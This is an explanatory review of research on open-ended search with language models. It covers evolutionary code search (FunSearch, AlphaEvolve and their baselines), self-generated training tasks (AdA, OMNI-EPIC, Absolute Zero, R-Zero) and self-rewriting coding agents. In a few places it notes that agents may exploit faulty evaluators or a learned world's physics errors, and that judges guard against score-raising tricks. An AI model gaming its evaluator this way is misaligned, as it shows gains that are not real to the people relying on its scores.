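A model that departs from human taste might be finding opportunities that people have missed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by giving six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collecting more than 90,000 research proposals, and comparing them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. By the study's measure, the papers shared only 11% to 14% of their ideas with one another, and the proposals' overlap with the papers was about 18% of that level. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than the papers' methods.

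Eleven reviewers then rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers averaged 71. Proposals that resembled a published paper scored 15 points below the papers, and those with no human counterpart scored 26 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

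That is probably right about most of them. But the reviewers correctly guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, which may have affected their scores. They also rated how likely the ideas were to succeed, and nobody carried the ideas out. A good idea that seemed hopeless to researchers in 2026 would have scored badly, so the test can't rule out that the proposals included such ideas, which it was meant to find.

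An open-ended search can benefit from the rare cases where human taste is wrong, provided that it still explores some of what that taste rejects. Suppose a judge approves 100 of the 1,000 artifacts in an archive, and the search has a budget of a million mutations. If the search multiplies the weight of each rejected artifact by 0.001, as OMNI does with boring tasks, each one gets about 10 mutations. If it instead reserves 10% of its budget for rejected artifacts, each gets about 111, while each approved artifact loses only about 9% of its share. This protects against the judge's mistakes using little compute when a mutation takes seconds to test, but it is much less attractive when every test is a long training run.

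How much human taste limits a search also depends on whether an objective test decides what survives. If one does, as in Go, taste only affects what the search tries first, and a poor judge mostly wastes time. Without such a test, the same judge also decides what survives, so a discovery it can't recognise disappears from the archive, however good the mutation operator was.

One way past this limit is to start with a judge that reflects human taste and keep retraining it on which artifacts led to later discoveries, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its own search. The judge could then favour stepping stones that no person would have picked. But it would learn slowly, because the value of a stepping stone may become clear only after thousands of further mutations, and it would still need a reliable way to tell whether the search had found something good.

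## Whether evolutionary search beats repeated sampling from the same model

For some problems in mathematics and engineering, a computer can reliably score any proposed answer. These problems are good for testing what evolutionary search adds to a language model. A researcher can run the same model twice with the same budget each time, once to keep rewriting its earlier programs and once to write new ones from scratch, and compare the best results.

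### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applies FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 code-evolution system, to the problem of finding the largest cap set. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 at every position. For n = 8 there are 6,561 possible lists, and no computer can try every combination of them.

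FunSearch doesn't evolve the set itself. People write a skeleton program, which goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless that would break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities, and the first version gives every list a priority of 0. From there the system repeats four steps:

1. It picks two parent programs from its database, which holds the programs that ran correctly. The database consists of separate populations called islands. Both parents come from the same island, and programs with high scores and short code are more likely to be chosen.
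2. It writes a prompt that shows the two priority functions as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and ends with the heading of version 2. The model fills in the rest.
3. The evaluator runs the new program within limits on time and memory. It discards programs that fail or produce an invalid set, and scores the others by the size of their sets.
4. The new program joins the database. From time to time the system empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

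For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. For n from 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes.

FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. The old bound meant that each extra position multiplies the size by at least 2.2180 in the long run, and FunSearch first raised this to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in how the winning program treated the positions, and restricted FunSearch to sets with that symmetry. Searching this much smaller space raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after the researchers had narrowed the search. The true value is still very uncertain, because the best upper bound is 2.756.

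### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present a more general successor, also from Google DeepMind:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Programs per search | Millions | Thousands |
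| Scores it can pursue | One | Several at once |

In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies the evaluator. The system draws a parent and a few other programs for inspiration from a database that combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. The prompt includes these programs and their scores, along with instructions and any equations or papers the user adds. The model can also suggest better instructions, which evolve in a separate database. In the original version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many of the ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasional better ones, usually as edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on each new program first, then runs tests that need more compute only if the program does well.

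AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. On more than 50 other open problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. For example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

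Google also uses the results. One evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another sped up an important operation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

Other researchers have since built on AlphaEvolve or imitated it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, uses AlphaEvolve with other tools on 67 problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

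### Scores that people set

People choose the goals for both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the score can reflect small improvements, and they excluded theorem proving because it was unclear how to score a half-finished proof. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to supply working code and the measures to improve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

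The results are therefore good evidence that language models can mutate programs usefully, which is half of what Hughes and colleagues need. The results provide little evidence about open-endedness, because neither system has to determine what is worth making. A diverse database doesn't change this, because the diversity is meant to help reach a higher score.

### When unfinished programs are worth keeping

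Storing partial successes can spare a weak model most of the attempts it would otherwise need. If a program needs two improvements and the model finds each in 1 attempt out of 100, storing the first before searching for the second takes about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 10,000 to find both in the same attempt.

The saving depends on the first improvement raising the program's score. If the half-finished program scores the same as the original, the search won't favour it. About one in 100 stored programs will contain the first improvement, so picking a parent at random and then finding the second improvement works about once in 10,000 attempts, and the archive saves almost nothing. If the first improvement lowers the score, only a diverse archive is likely to keep it.

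Building on earlier programs also has drawbacks, which matter more as the model improves and the saving shrinks. Prompts that contain earlier programs are more expensive, and the model has to wait for a program's test results before building on it, whereas independent samples can all run at the same time.

### What the developers found when they removed evolution

Both development teams tested their systems with parts removed. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports such a test on a problem related to cap sets, where a perfect answer contains 3,003 lists. Each version had five runs:

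| Version of FunSearch | Runs with a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One parent in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of several | 0 |
| No evolution (the original prompt every time) | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |

Two successes against none could easily be luck, but the full system also found larger sets on average than any other version. According to the supplement, evolution and the skeleton were particularly critical. The language model mattered too. When random mutations replaced it, no run got within 240 lists of a perfect answer, even after more than 50 million programs.

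Novikov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both problems for the same amount of computation, as we would expect from the two-step calculation. One of the evolved programs for matrix multiplication took 15 mutations, which changed, among other things, how it started, measured its errors and corrected them. The evaluator could reward small gains because it scored programs on both the fewest multiplications they found and how often they reached that number.

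These tests compare a complete evolutionary system with a model that gets no information from its earlier attempts. Neither team tested a simpler search that shows the model some of its earlier programs but has no islands, grid or mixture of models.

### Simple baselines at the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two simple baselines. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, starts with a batch of independent programs, then shows the model a few that ran successfully and asks for a new one. In the mathematical tests, sequential sampling produced ten batches of 20 programs before restarting from scratch. After the first batch, each prompt contained three randomly chosen programs from the previous batch and their scores.

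Sequential sampling is itself a very basic kind of evolution. It builds on earlier programs, but the system doesn't favour high-scoring ones when it picks them. But the model can see the scores, so it may do some of the selecting.

Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with purpose-built systems on four kinds of task. The main rival was ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, where Risi works. The last two columns show how often each baseline equalled or beat the purpose-built system:

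| Task | Budget | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten hard optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Designing an agent for competition mathematics | About 50 agents tested | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | About even with ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

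At least one baseline was competitive in every setting, although independent sampling did poorly in the machine learning competitions. Programs there almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to give both baselines an extra step in which the model debugged its code.

The agents in the last row are programs that call a small language model several times to answer a question. The bigger problem here was the evaluator. Each search tested its agents on only 90 answers, so the winner was often lucky, and the winning agents' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. All of them did worse than asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising candidates from independent sampling more thoroughly, they found an agent about as good as taking the most common of ten answers. An evolutionary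 search that builds on lucky winners has the same problem in every generation.

The mathematical results show where the methods differ. A higher number is better in every row except the last:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles in a square (sum of radii) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spread 11 points in a triangle (smallest area between any three) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
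| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its figures are only for reference. Even so, sequential sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine problems, including a slight improvement on its circle packing. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a difference on any one problem may not mean much.

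### How people set up the search

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the choice of search algorithm matters much less than the space it searches. Their best example is the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve worked with a family of functions from an earlier paper by mathematicians and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the formula and allowed eight terms instead of four. With these changes, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

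The reverse also holds. With the radius of the circles capped at 0.1, below the largest radius in good packings, every method stopped at 2.514.

The prompt also affects results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Both baselines, however, did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one. A developer who tunes a prompt for a new system and then compares the results with published numbers can easily mistake the prompt's effect for the algorithm's.

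This supports part of the case for open-ended search but undermines the evidence for it. Gideoni and colleagues call current systems a confined form of open-endedness, because people choose the formulation, the hints and the evaluator, which improve the results most. A system that could improve its own formulation of the problem would be much more useful than one with a better archive. But these experiments don't show that open-ended algorithms would be good at this.

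The data don't show that all methods will reach the same ceiling. With $20, no method came close to 593 spheres, or even the 592 that mathematicians already had. That problem may need a long series of small improvements, and the experiment stopped too early to show which method would make them. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings probably hold at much larger budgets, and cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues on formal proofs. In that study, a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. This is useful support because several of the study's researchers also worked on AlphaEvolve and have no obvious reason to play it down, but it covers only one kind of task.

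### TurboEvolve

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the cost of evolutionary search. It builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source system, and prompts the model for several distinct programs in each call instead of one. If reading the prompt costs 3 cents and writing a program costs 1 cent, five separate calls cost 20 cents, while one call that returns five programs costs about 8 cents. The model can also see the programs it has just written, so it is more likely to avoid near-copies, which were a problem when models mutated programs hundreds of times in a row.

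Each island starts with five programs per call. If three calls in a row leave the archive unchanged, the number rises by two, to a maximum of seven. If all three change the archive, the number falls by two, to a minimum of one. When earlier solutions are available, the system can also group them by similarity and start each island with a different group.

Yang and colleagues tested TurboEvolve on five of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and three tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors, using two Gemini models and five runs per setting. They first ran TurboEvolve until it had evaluated 800 programs for each mathematical problem or 100 for each graphics processor task, then gave every competing method a budget equal to TurboEvolve's average spending on model calls. They report that TurboEvolve produced better results for the money and varied less between runs.

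These controls are stricter than a comparison with published scores, and repeated runs make a lucky result less likely. The results suggest that the design of an evolutionary system can still matter on a small budget. But asking for several different programs in one call doesn't require an archive, so a researcher could just as easily do it with independent sampling and might gain part of TurboEvolve's advantage.

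### How all of this can be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies removed different things. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did worse without any memory of earlier programs. Sequential sampling, which keeps a short memory, equalled or beat more results from purpose-built systems than independent sampling did, both on the mathematical problems and in the machine learning competitions. So the results mostly show that building on earlier programs can help, but they conflict on whether extra machinery such as islands and archives also helps. FunSearch did worse with only one island, while ShinkaEvolve's islands and archive improved its results little.

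Model strength probably explains some of this disagreement. FunSearch used a fast 2023 model and about two million programs to find its perfect answer, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Storing partial solutions helps less when the model can write a good optimisation program in one attempt, at least on these problems.

Which method wins can also depend on the budget and the difficulty of the problem. One FunSearch experiment cost $800 to $1,400, according to the paper's supplement, compared with $20 in the baseline study. On an easy problem, extra money makes no difference. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found that four methods had nearly identical scores on circle packing after 5 million tokens (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). On all four longer software tasks, their own method trailed its best rival at a quarter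 of the budget and led at the end, though each result comes from a single run. They also cite experiments in which coding agents at first improved faster than independent sampling but fell below it as their sessions grew longer, so more memory isn't always better.

### A comparison that could decide the matter

Researchers could run four searches with the same model, instructions, evaluator and total cost:

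- independent sampling
- sequential sampling from randomly chosen earlier programs
- a search that always rewrites the best program so far
- a search with a diverse archive

Each search on the list builds on the one before, adding first memory, then selection by score, then diversity. The researchers would record the best scores at budgets of, say, $20, $200 and $2,000, over ten or more runs. The problems would need room for improvement even at the largest budget, and some should have a known solution that is hard to reach without passing through worse programs. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether the benefits of evolution disappear as models improve or move to harder problems.

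If rewriting the best program works as well everywhere as a diverse archive, then memory and selection are enough, and stepping stones that look bad at first matter less than Clune and others believe. A diverse archive that keeps improving after the other searches stall would be much stronger evidence for their view than any of the records so far.

Because a problem's formulation mattered so much, a fifth search should let the model change it too, subject to a final check that the model cannot alter. For the uncertainty inequality, the model could choose its own family of functions, and the check would confirm that the resulting bound is valid. People would still set the goal, but the system would have to find for itself the kind of change that brought the bound to 0.3482.

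## Whether generated tasks and environments can sustain learning

Code evolution starts from a problem that somebody has already set. A system meant to keep learning on its own also needs new problems, and most possible problems would teach it nothing. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by comparing its more and less successful attempts at a task. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each task. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, more than 99% of the groups of eight will contain both a success and a failure. If its chance is 1% or 99%, only about 8% of them will.

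As the learner improves, tasks that were too hard become useful and useful ones become trivial, so no fixed set of tasks stays useful forever. POET dealt with this by admitting only obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. A generator also has to keep its tasks varied and correct, because puzzles can be at the right difficulty even when they are nearly identical or come with wrong answers.

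### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind trained AdA, an agent that learns new games in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines one of 50,000 worlds with one of 500,000 games, which makes 25 billion tasks. A game has a goal and some rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Some of the rules can be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment.

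AdA gets up to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each training task and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. During testing, its parameters stay fixed, so any improvement between attempts comes from information it has gathered about the game.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy for AdA, so the system keeps an archive of promising ones. It estimates AdA's regret on each task, which is how far AdA's score falls below the best it could have achieved. Some of the time AdA trains on tasks from the archive. The rest of the time the system tests a random new task. If the new task has higher regret than the lowest-regret task in the archive, it replaces that task. AdA did much better with this selection than with random tasks. The archive tasks also became more complex during training, even though the system never selected for complexity.

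On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players. It failed at a few that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation rarely came up in training, so even billions of combinations of the same elements can leave out an important kind of experience.

Hughes and colleagues, four of whom had worked on AdA, attribute its plateau after about a month to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They think AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times more computation.

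Bauer and colleagues tested both limits. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks raised scores on unseen tasks, and a larger network gained more from the increase than a smaller one. Agents trained in simpler environments benefited less from a larger network. At first, a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. It did better only when it spent its first 4 billion frames of training partly imitating a small agent that was already trained. Repeating this step brought diminishing returns.

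These changes are the most likely ways to delay the plateau, but the experiments measured the agents' scores, not how much longer they kept learning.

### Environments written as code

AdA's designers wrote the language that describes its tasks. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that stores working skills in a library, instead used a language model to propose what to try next. Hughes and colleagues credit it with unlocking the game's technology tree, in which simple tools make better ones possible, but Minecraft's designers had supplied both the world and the tree.

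OMNI-EPIC, the successor to OMNI, lets the language model write the world too. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The system picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that agents failed to learn. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in words.
2. The model writes Python code for the world and the rewards, plus a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries to fix it, up to five times.
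3. A second prompt compares the new task with its closest neighbours in the archive. If the model doesn't find it interestingly new, the system discards it.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier one.
5. If the agent passes the test, the task enters the archive as solved. Otherwise the model changes the environment to make learning easier, and the agent tries again. After a set number of tries, the task enters the archive as a failure.

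The agents controlled a robot modelled on R2-D2, with six possible actions. In one run, an agent learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The model then combined the moving segments with the gaps from an earlier bridge, and a copy of the agent learned to cross the new bridge too. When another agent failed an obstacle course, the model produced one with fewer obstacles. In this run the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one task as uninteresting.

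Faldor and colleagues did only five short runs of this kind because training was expensive. A separate run of 200 iterations produced a much wider range of tasks, from kicking balls at moving targets to fetching objects from connected rooms. But no agent trained in that run, and the system assumed that every task could be learned. The run therefore shows only that the model can keep proposing tasks, not that an agent can keep learning from them.

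They then compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that had no instruction to generate interesting tasks. In simulated runs, three for each version, the full system's tasks covered more of a map of task descriptions. In runs with real training, five for each version, they counted the tasks that were learnable, eventually solved and judged interesting by a foundation model. The full system's count kept rising until the runs ended and finished above the others. Enhanced POET used the same count without the interestingness requirement. Adding that requirement favors the full system, since one of the other versions was not designed to meet it.

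The success test is a bigger problem. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the test 72.7% of the time. If the people were right and the test's mistakes were independent, then for four tasks that build on one another, the test would judge all four correctly only 28% of the time.

OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate specialist agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that these agents do well on other tasks. The archive can therefore keep growing without any single agent becoming more capable.

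### Absolute Zero

Language models can also write practice problems for themselves. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), one model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. Suppose it proposes a program that doubles a number and adds 1, together with the input 3. A computer runs the program and gets 7. There are now three kinds of problem to set:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
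- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The model doesn't need to know the answer to a problem it writes, because the computer gets the answer by running the program. The system rejects programs that crash or give different results when run twice.

The same model learns to propose better problems through a second reward. If the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − p, except that it receives nothing when p is 0 or 1. An obvious alternative would be a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, such as 1 − 2|p − ½|. With eight attempts, they compare as follows:

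| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward that peaks at half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward favours problems that are hard but that the solver can sometimes solve. The proposer gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails, but gets nothing if every attempt fails, as usually happens with almost impossible problems. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

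Zhao and colleagues started with models that had learned from human text and code, then trained them only on problems the models had proposed. For coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average score on outside code and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, even though the earlier model had trained on problems chosen by people. After 200 training steps, the two larger models were still improving on the kinds of problem they had practised, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

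The middle model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on code. This is some of the best evidence that practice on self-generated tasks can improve performance on other kinds of task. However, the original model had presumably been trained on a lot of mathematics, so the practice may partly have taught it to use what it had already learned.

The proposer's reward contributed surprisingly little. In tests with a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. With an untrained proposer, the score still rose to 45.4, or 80% of that gain. It reached only 43.8 when the proposer had a fixed prompt and was no longer shown earlier problems to differ from. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more in this experiment than fine control of difficulty.

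### Rewarding uncertainty

In R-Zero, also from 2025, one model (the proposer) writes questions and another (the solver) answers each of them several times. The system has no program that can compute the correct answer, so it relies on the most common one. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), the proposer earns a reward for questions that leave the solver uncertain, minus a penalty for repetition.

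A question with no correct answer can leave the solver as uncertain as a difficult one. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) investigated why R-Zero gets worse over repeated rounds. A strong language model checked 200 questions from each of five rounds and judged 76.5% valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The drop is far too large to be sampling error, though the figures depend on that model's judgement.

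R-Zero's filter increased the share of invalid questions. It keeps a question only if between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. Suppose a pool contains 60 valid and 40 invalid questions. If more than 80% of the solver's answers agree on each of 36 easy valid questions, the filter removes them. The solver's answers to invalid questions are more scattered, so perhaps only 10 of those questions fall outside the range. That leaves 24 valid and 30 invalid questions, raising the invalid share from 40% to 56%.

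*Questioning the Questions* tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training one model on the original questions and another on repaired versions. The two models did about equally well at first. The model trained on repaired questions then pulled ahead, finishing with an average of 49.9 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the other. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes, such as questions becoming too similar.

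### Whether later systems last longer

Results from the 2026 systems are mixed. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Its solvers peaked within about 50 training steps, and further rounds eventually added little or nothing. By contrast, *MM-Zero* (2026), which generates images and questions about them, was still improving when its run ended. Its solver's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and two extra rounds improved average accuracy further.

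*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* presents Prism, which changes how R-Zero rewards and initialises its proposer. But its experiments ran both systems for only four rounds, fewer than the five over which R-Zero's questions deteriorated. Two of its comparison systems add outside material. R-Few shows the proposer a few examples labelled by people, and SPICE writes questions about passages from a collection of documents. This should make the questions less likely to drift, but both systems then depend partly on what people have already written.

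Other systems get new tasks from the software an agent uses. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that explore unfamiliar programs and turn the operations they discover into exercises. Others turn an agent's failed attempts into new tasks, and some write a program to check each task. Socratic-SWE builds new software repair problems from records of how an agent solved earlier ones. Real software offers much more variety than short Python puzzles, and a computer can still check many of the results. However, a check can be wrong, as it could be in OMNI-EPIC.

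### Tasks without exact answers

Much useful work has no single correct answer that a computer can check a response against. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-generated training to one such task, writing long research reports. Its system, HOTE, has a proposer that sets research questions, a solver that writes reports, and a judge.

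The judge compares several reports on the same question and writes criteria based on their strengths and weaknesses. A report earns its reward by meeting these criteria. The judge also adds criteria against tricks that raise the score without improving the report. It then summarises the solver's common weaknesses, and the proposer uses the summary to write harder questions. The proposer's reward follows the same logic as Absolute Zero's. For each criterion, the reward is higher when the average report does badly and zero if no report passes.

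Piao and colleagues found that the proposer kept returning to the same topic when it saw all the previous questions together. They instead gave it different combinations of earlier questions, which kept the new ones more varied. They also took half of each training batch from the original set of tasks, so the system never trained only on its own questions.

HOTE trained for 1,300 steps, and its 8-billion-parameter model beat open models with up to 32 billion parameters on three research benchmarks. Scores on the original tasks rose during training, while scores on the generated tasks stayed about level. Piao and colleagues take this as a sign that the generated tasks kept getting harder as the solver improved. That is plausible, but the scores would also stay level if the judge's criteria became stricter or less sensible. The criteria change during training, but the judge is a fixed model,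 so it may keep missing the same faults. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of progress than the system's own scores.

### Learned worlds

A world model can serve as an environment without anyone writing code for every object. Hughes and colleagues suggest that learned simulators such as Google DeepMind's Genie could provide far larger and more realistic sets of tasks than hand-built ones. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a user move through it in real time. At its release, DeepMind said its limitations included a narrow range of actions and only a few minutes of continuous interaction.

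A few minutes would be enough for six of AdA's 40-second attempts, but not for building a house or running a long experiment. An agent that practises in a learned world may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes about physics, just as a search exploits a faulty evaluator.

Success is also harder to judge in a learned world. A program can read an object's exact position in an ordinary simulator, but a learned world may offer only images. Hughes and colleagues propose pairing world models with learned reward models that judge what happens. For OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues tried judging success with models that interpret images, but found them too inaccurate, so they used code instead. Later models may be better, but a realistic world doesn't by itself provide a reliable test of success.

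### How long a run would have to be

None of these systems has yet kept difficulty, variety and correctness all under control through a long run without fresh human tasks. Absolute Zero comes closest. It runs programs on a computer to guarantee correct answers, uses rewards to control difficulty, and prompts the model to vary its tasks. But it achieves this reliability by using only small programs that behave predictably, and its rewards don't favour programs worth understanding over arbitrary puzzles.

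Reports that a system was "still improving" are weak evidence against a plateau. Suppose a model gains 4 points in the first round and half the previous round's gain in each later round. It improves every round, but its total gain can never exceed 8 points. Another model gains a steady 1.55 points per round. After five rounds, both have gained 7.75 points. After ten, the first has gained just under 8 and the second 15.5. If benchmark scores were exact, the shapes of the two curves would show the difference earlier, but an error of a point or two in each score could easily hide it.

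It is better to judge the length of a run against the point at which a simpler version of the same system stalls than to set one number of rounds for all systems, partly because a round means something different in each. Enhanced POET, for example, kept finding new courses for three times as long as the original POET had. For a language model, a reasonable target would be a run five or ten times as long as the simpler version's, with gains in the second half not much smaller than those in the first.

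The gains should also show up on problems that neither the proposer nor its judge helped to write. People would need to check a sample of generated tasks regularly, because a drop in the share of valid tasks may reveal a problem before benchmark scores do. Researchers should also train another copy of the model for the same amount on a fixed set of human-written problems. If both copies stall at the same level, the generator has saved people the work of writing problems but hasn't kept the model learning any longer than the fixed set did.

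## Whether systems that rewrite themselves get better at improving themselves

A task generator changes what a system practises, but people wrote the procedure that turns practice into improvement, and that procedure usually stays the same however capable the system becomes. Recursive self-improvement requires the procedure to improve too. The most direct attempts at this are coding agents that rewrite their own code. Their designers hope that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at reprogramming itself.

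A system can get better at tasks without getting better at improving itself, and a benchmark score measures only its performance on tasks. Similarly, a runner who follows the same training plan for years may become much faster without learning anything about training. To find out whether she had also become a better coach, someone would have to have her train a beginner and compare the results with what she could have achieved years earlier.

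### When gains compound

A system that gains 10 points in its first round and half as much in each round after that will always gain less than 20 points in total, even on a scale with no upper limit. If each gain is instead r times the previous one, with r below 1, the total approaches 10 / (1 − r).

| Ratio r | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 20 |
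| 0.9 | 3.9 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 23.6 | 159.4 | No limit |

The total grows without limit only if the ratio stays at or above 1. Progress is steady at exactly 1 and accelerates from round to round only above 1. Speeding up the rounds doesn't change the eventual total, so a system whose gains halve each time would reach its 20 points sooner but gain no more than that.

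The ratio depends on how good the improver has become and on how hard the next improvement is to find. If a system gets 40% better at finding improvements but the next one is twice as hard to find, the ratio is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7, so its gains shrink even though it has become a better improver. An experiment can therefore show that a system has become better at improving itself without showing that its gains will keep growing.

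### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine had to prove that each change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it uses them. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

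1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many working children lowers them, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. It analyses the logs of the parent's benchmark tests and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

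The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view and replace particular lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

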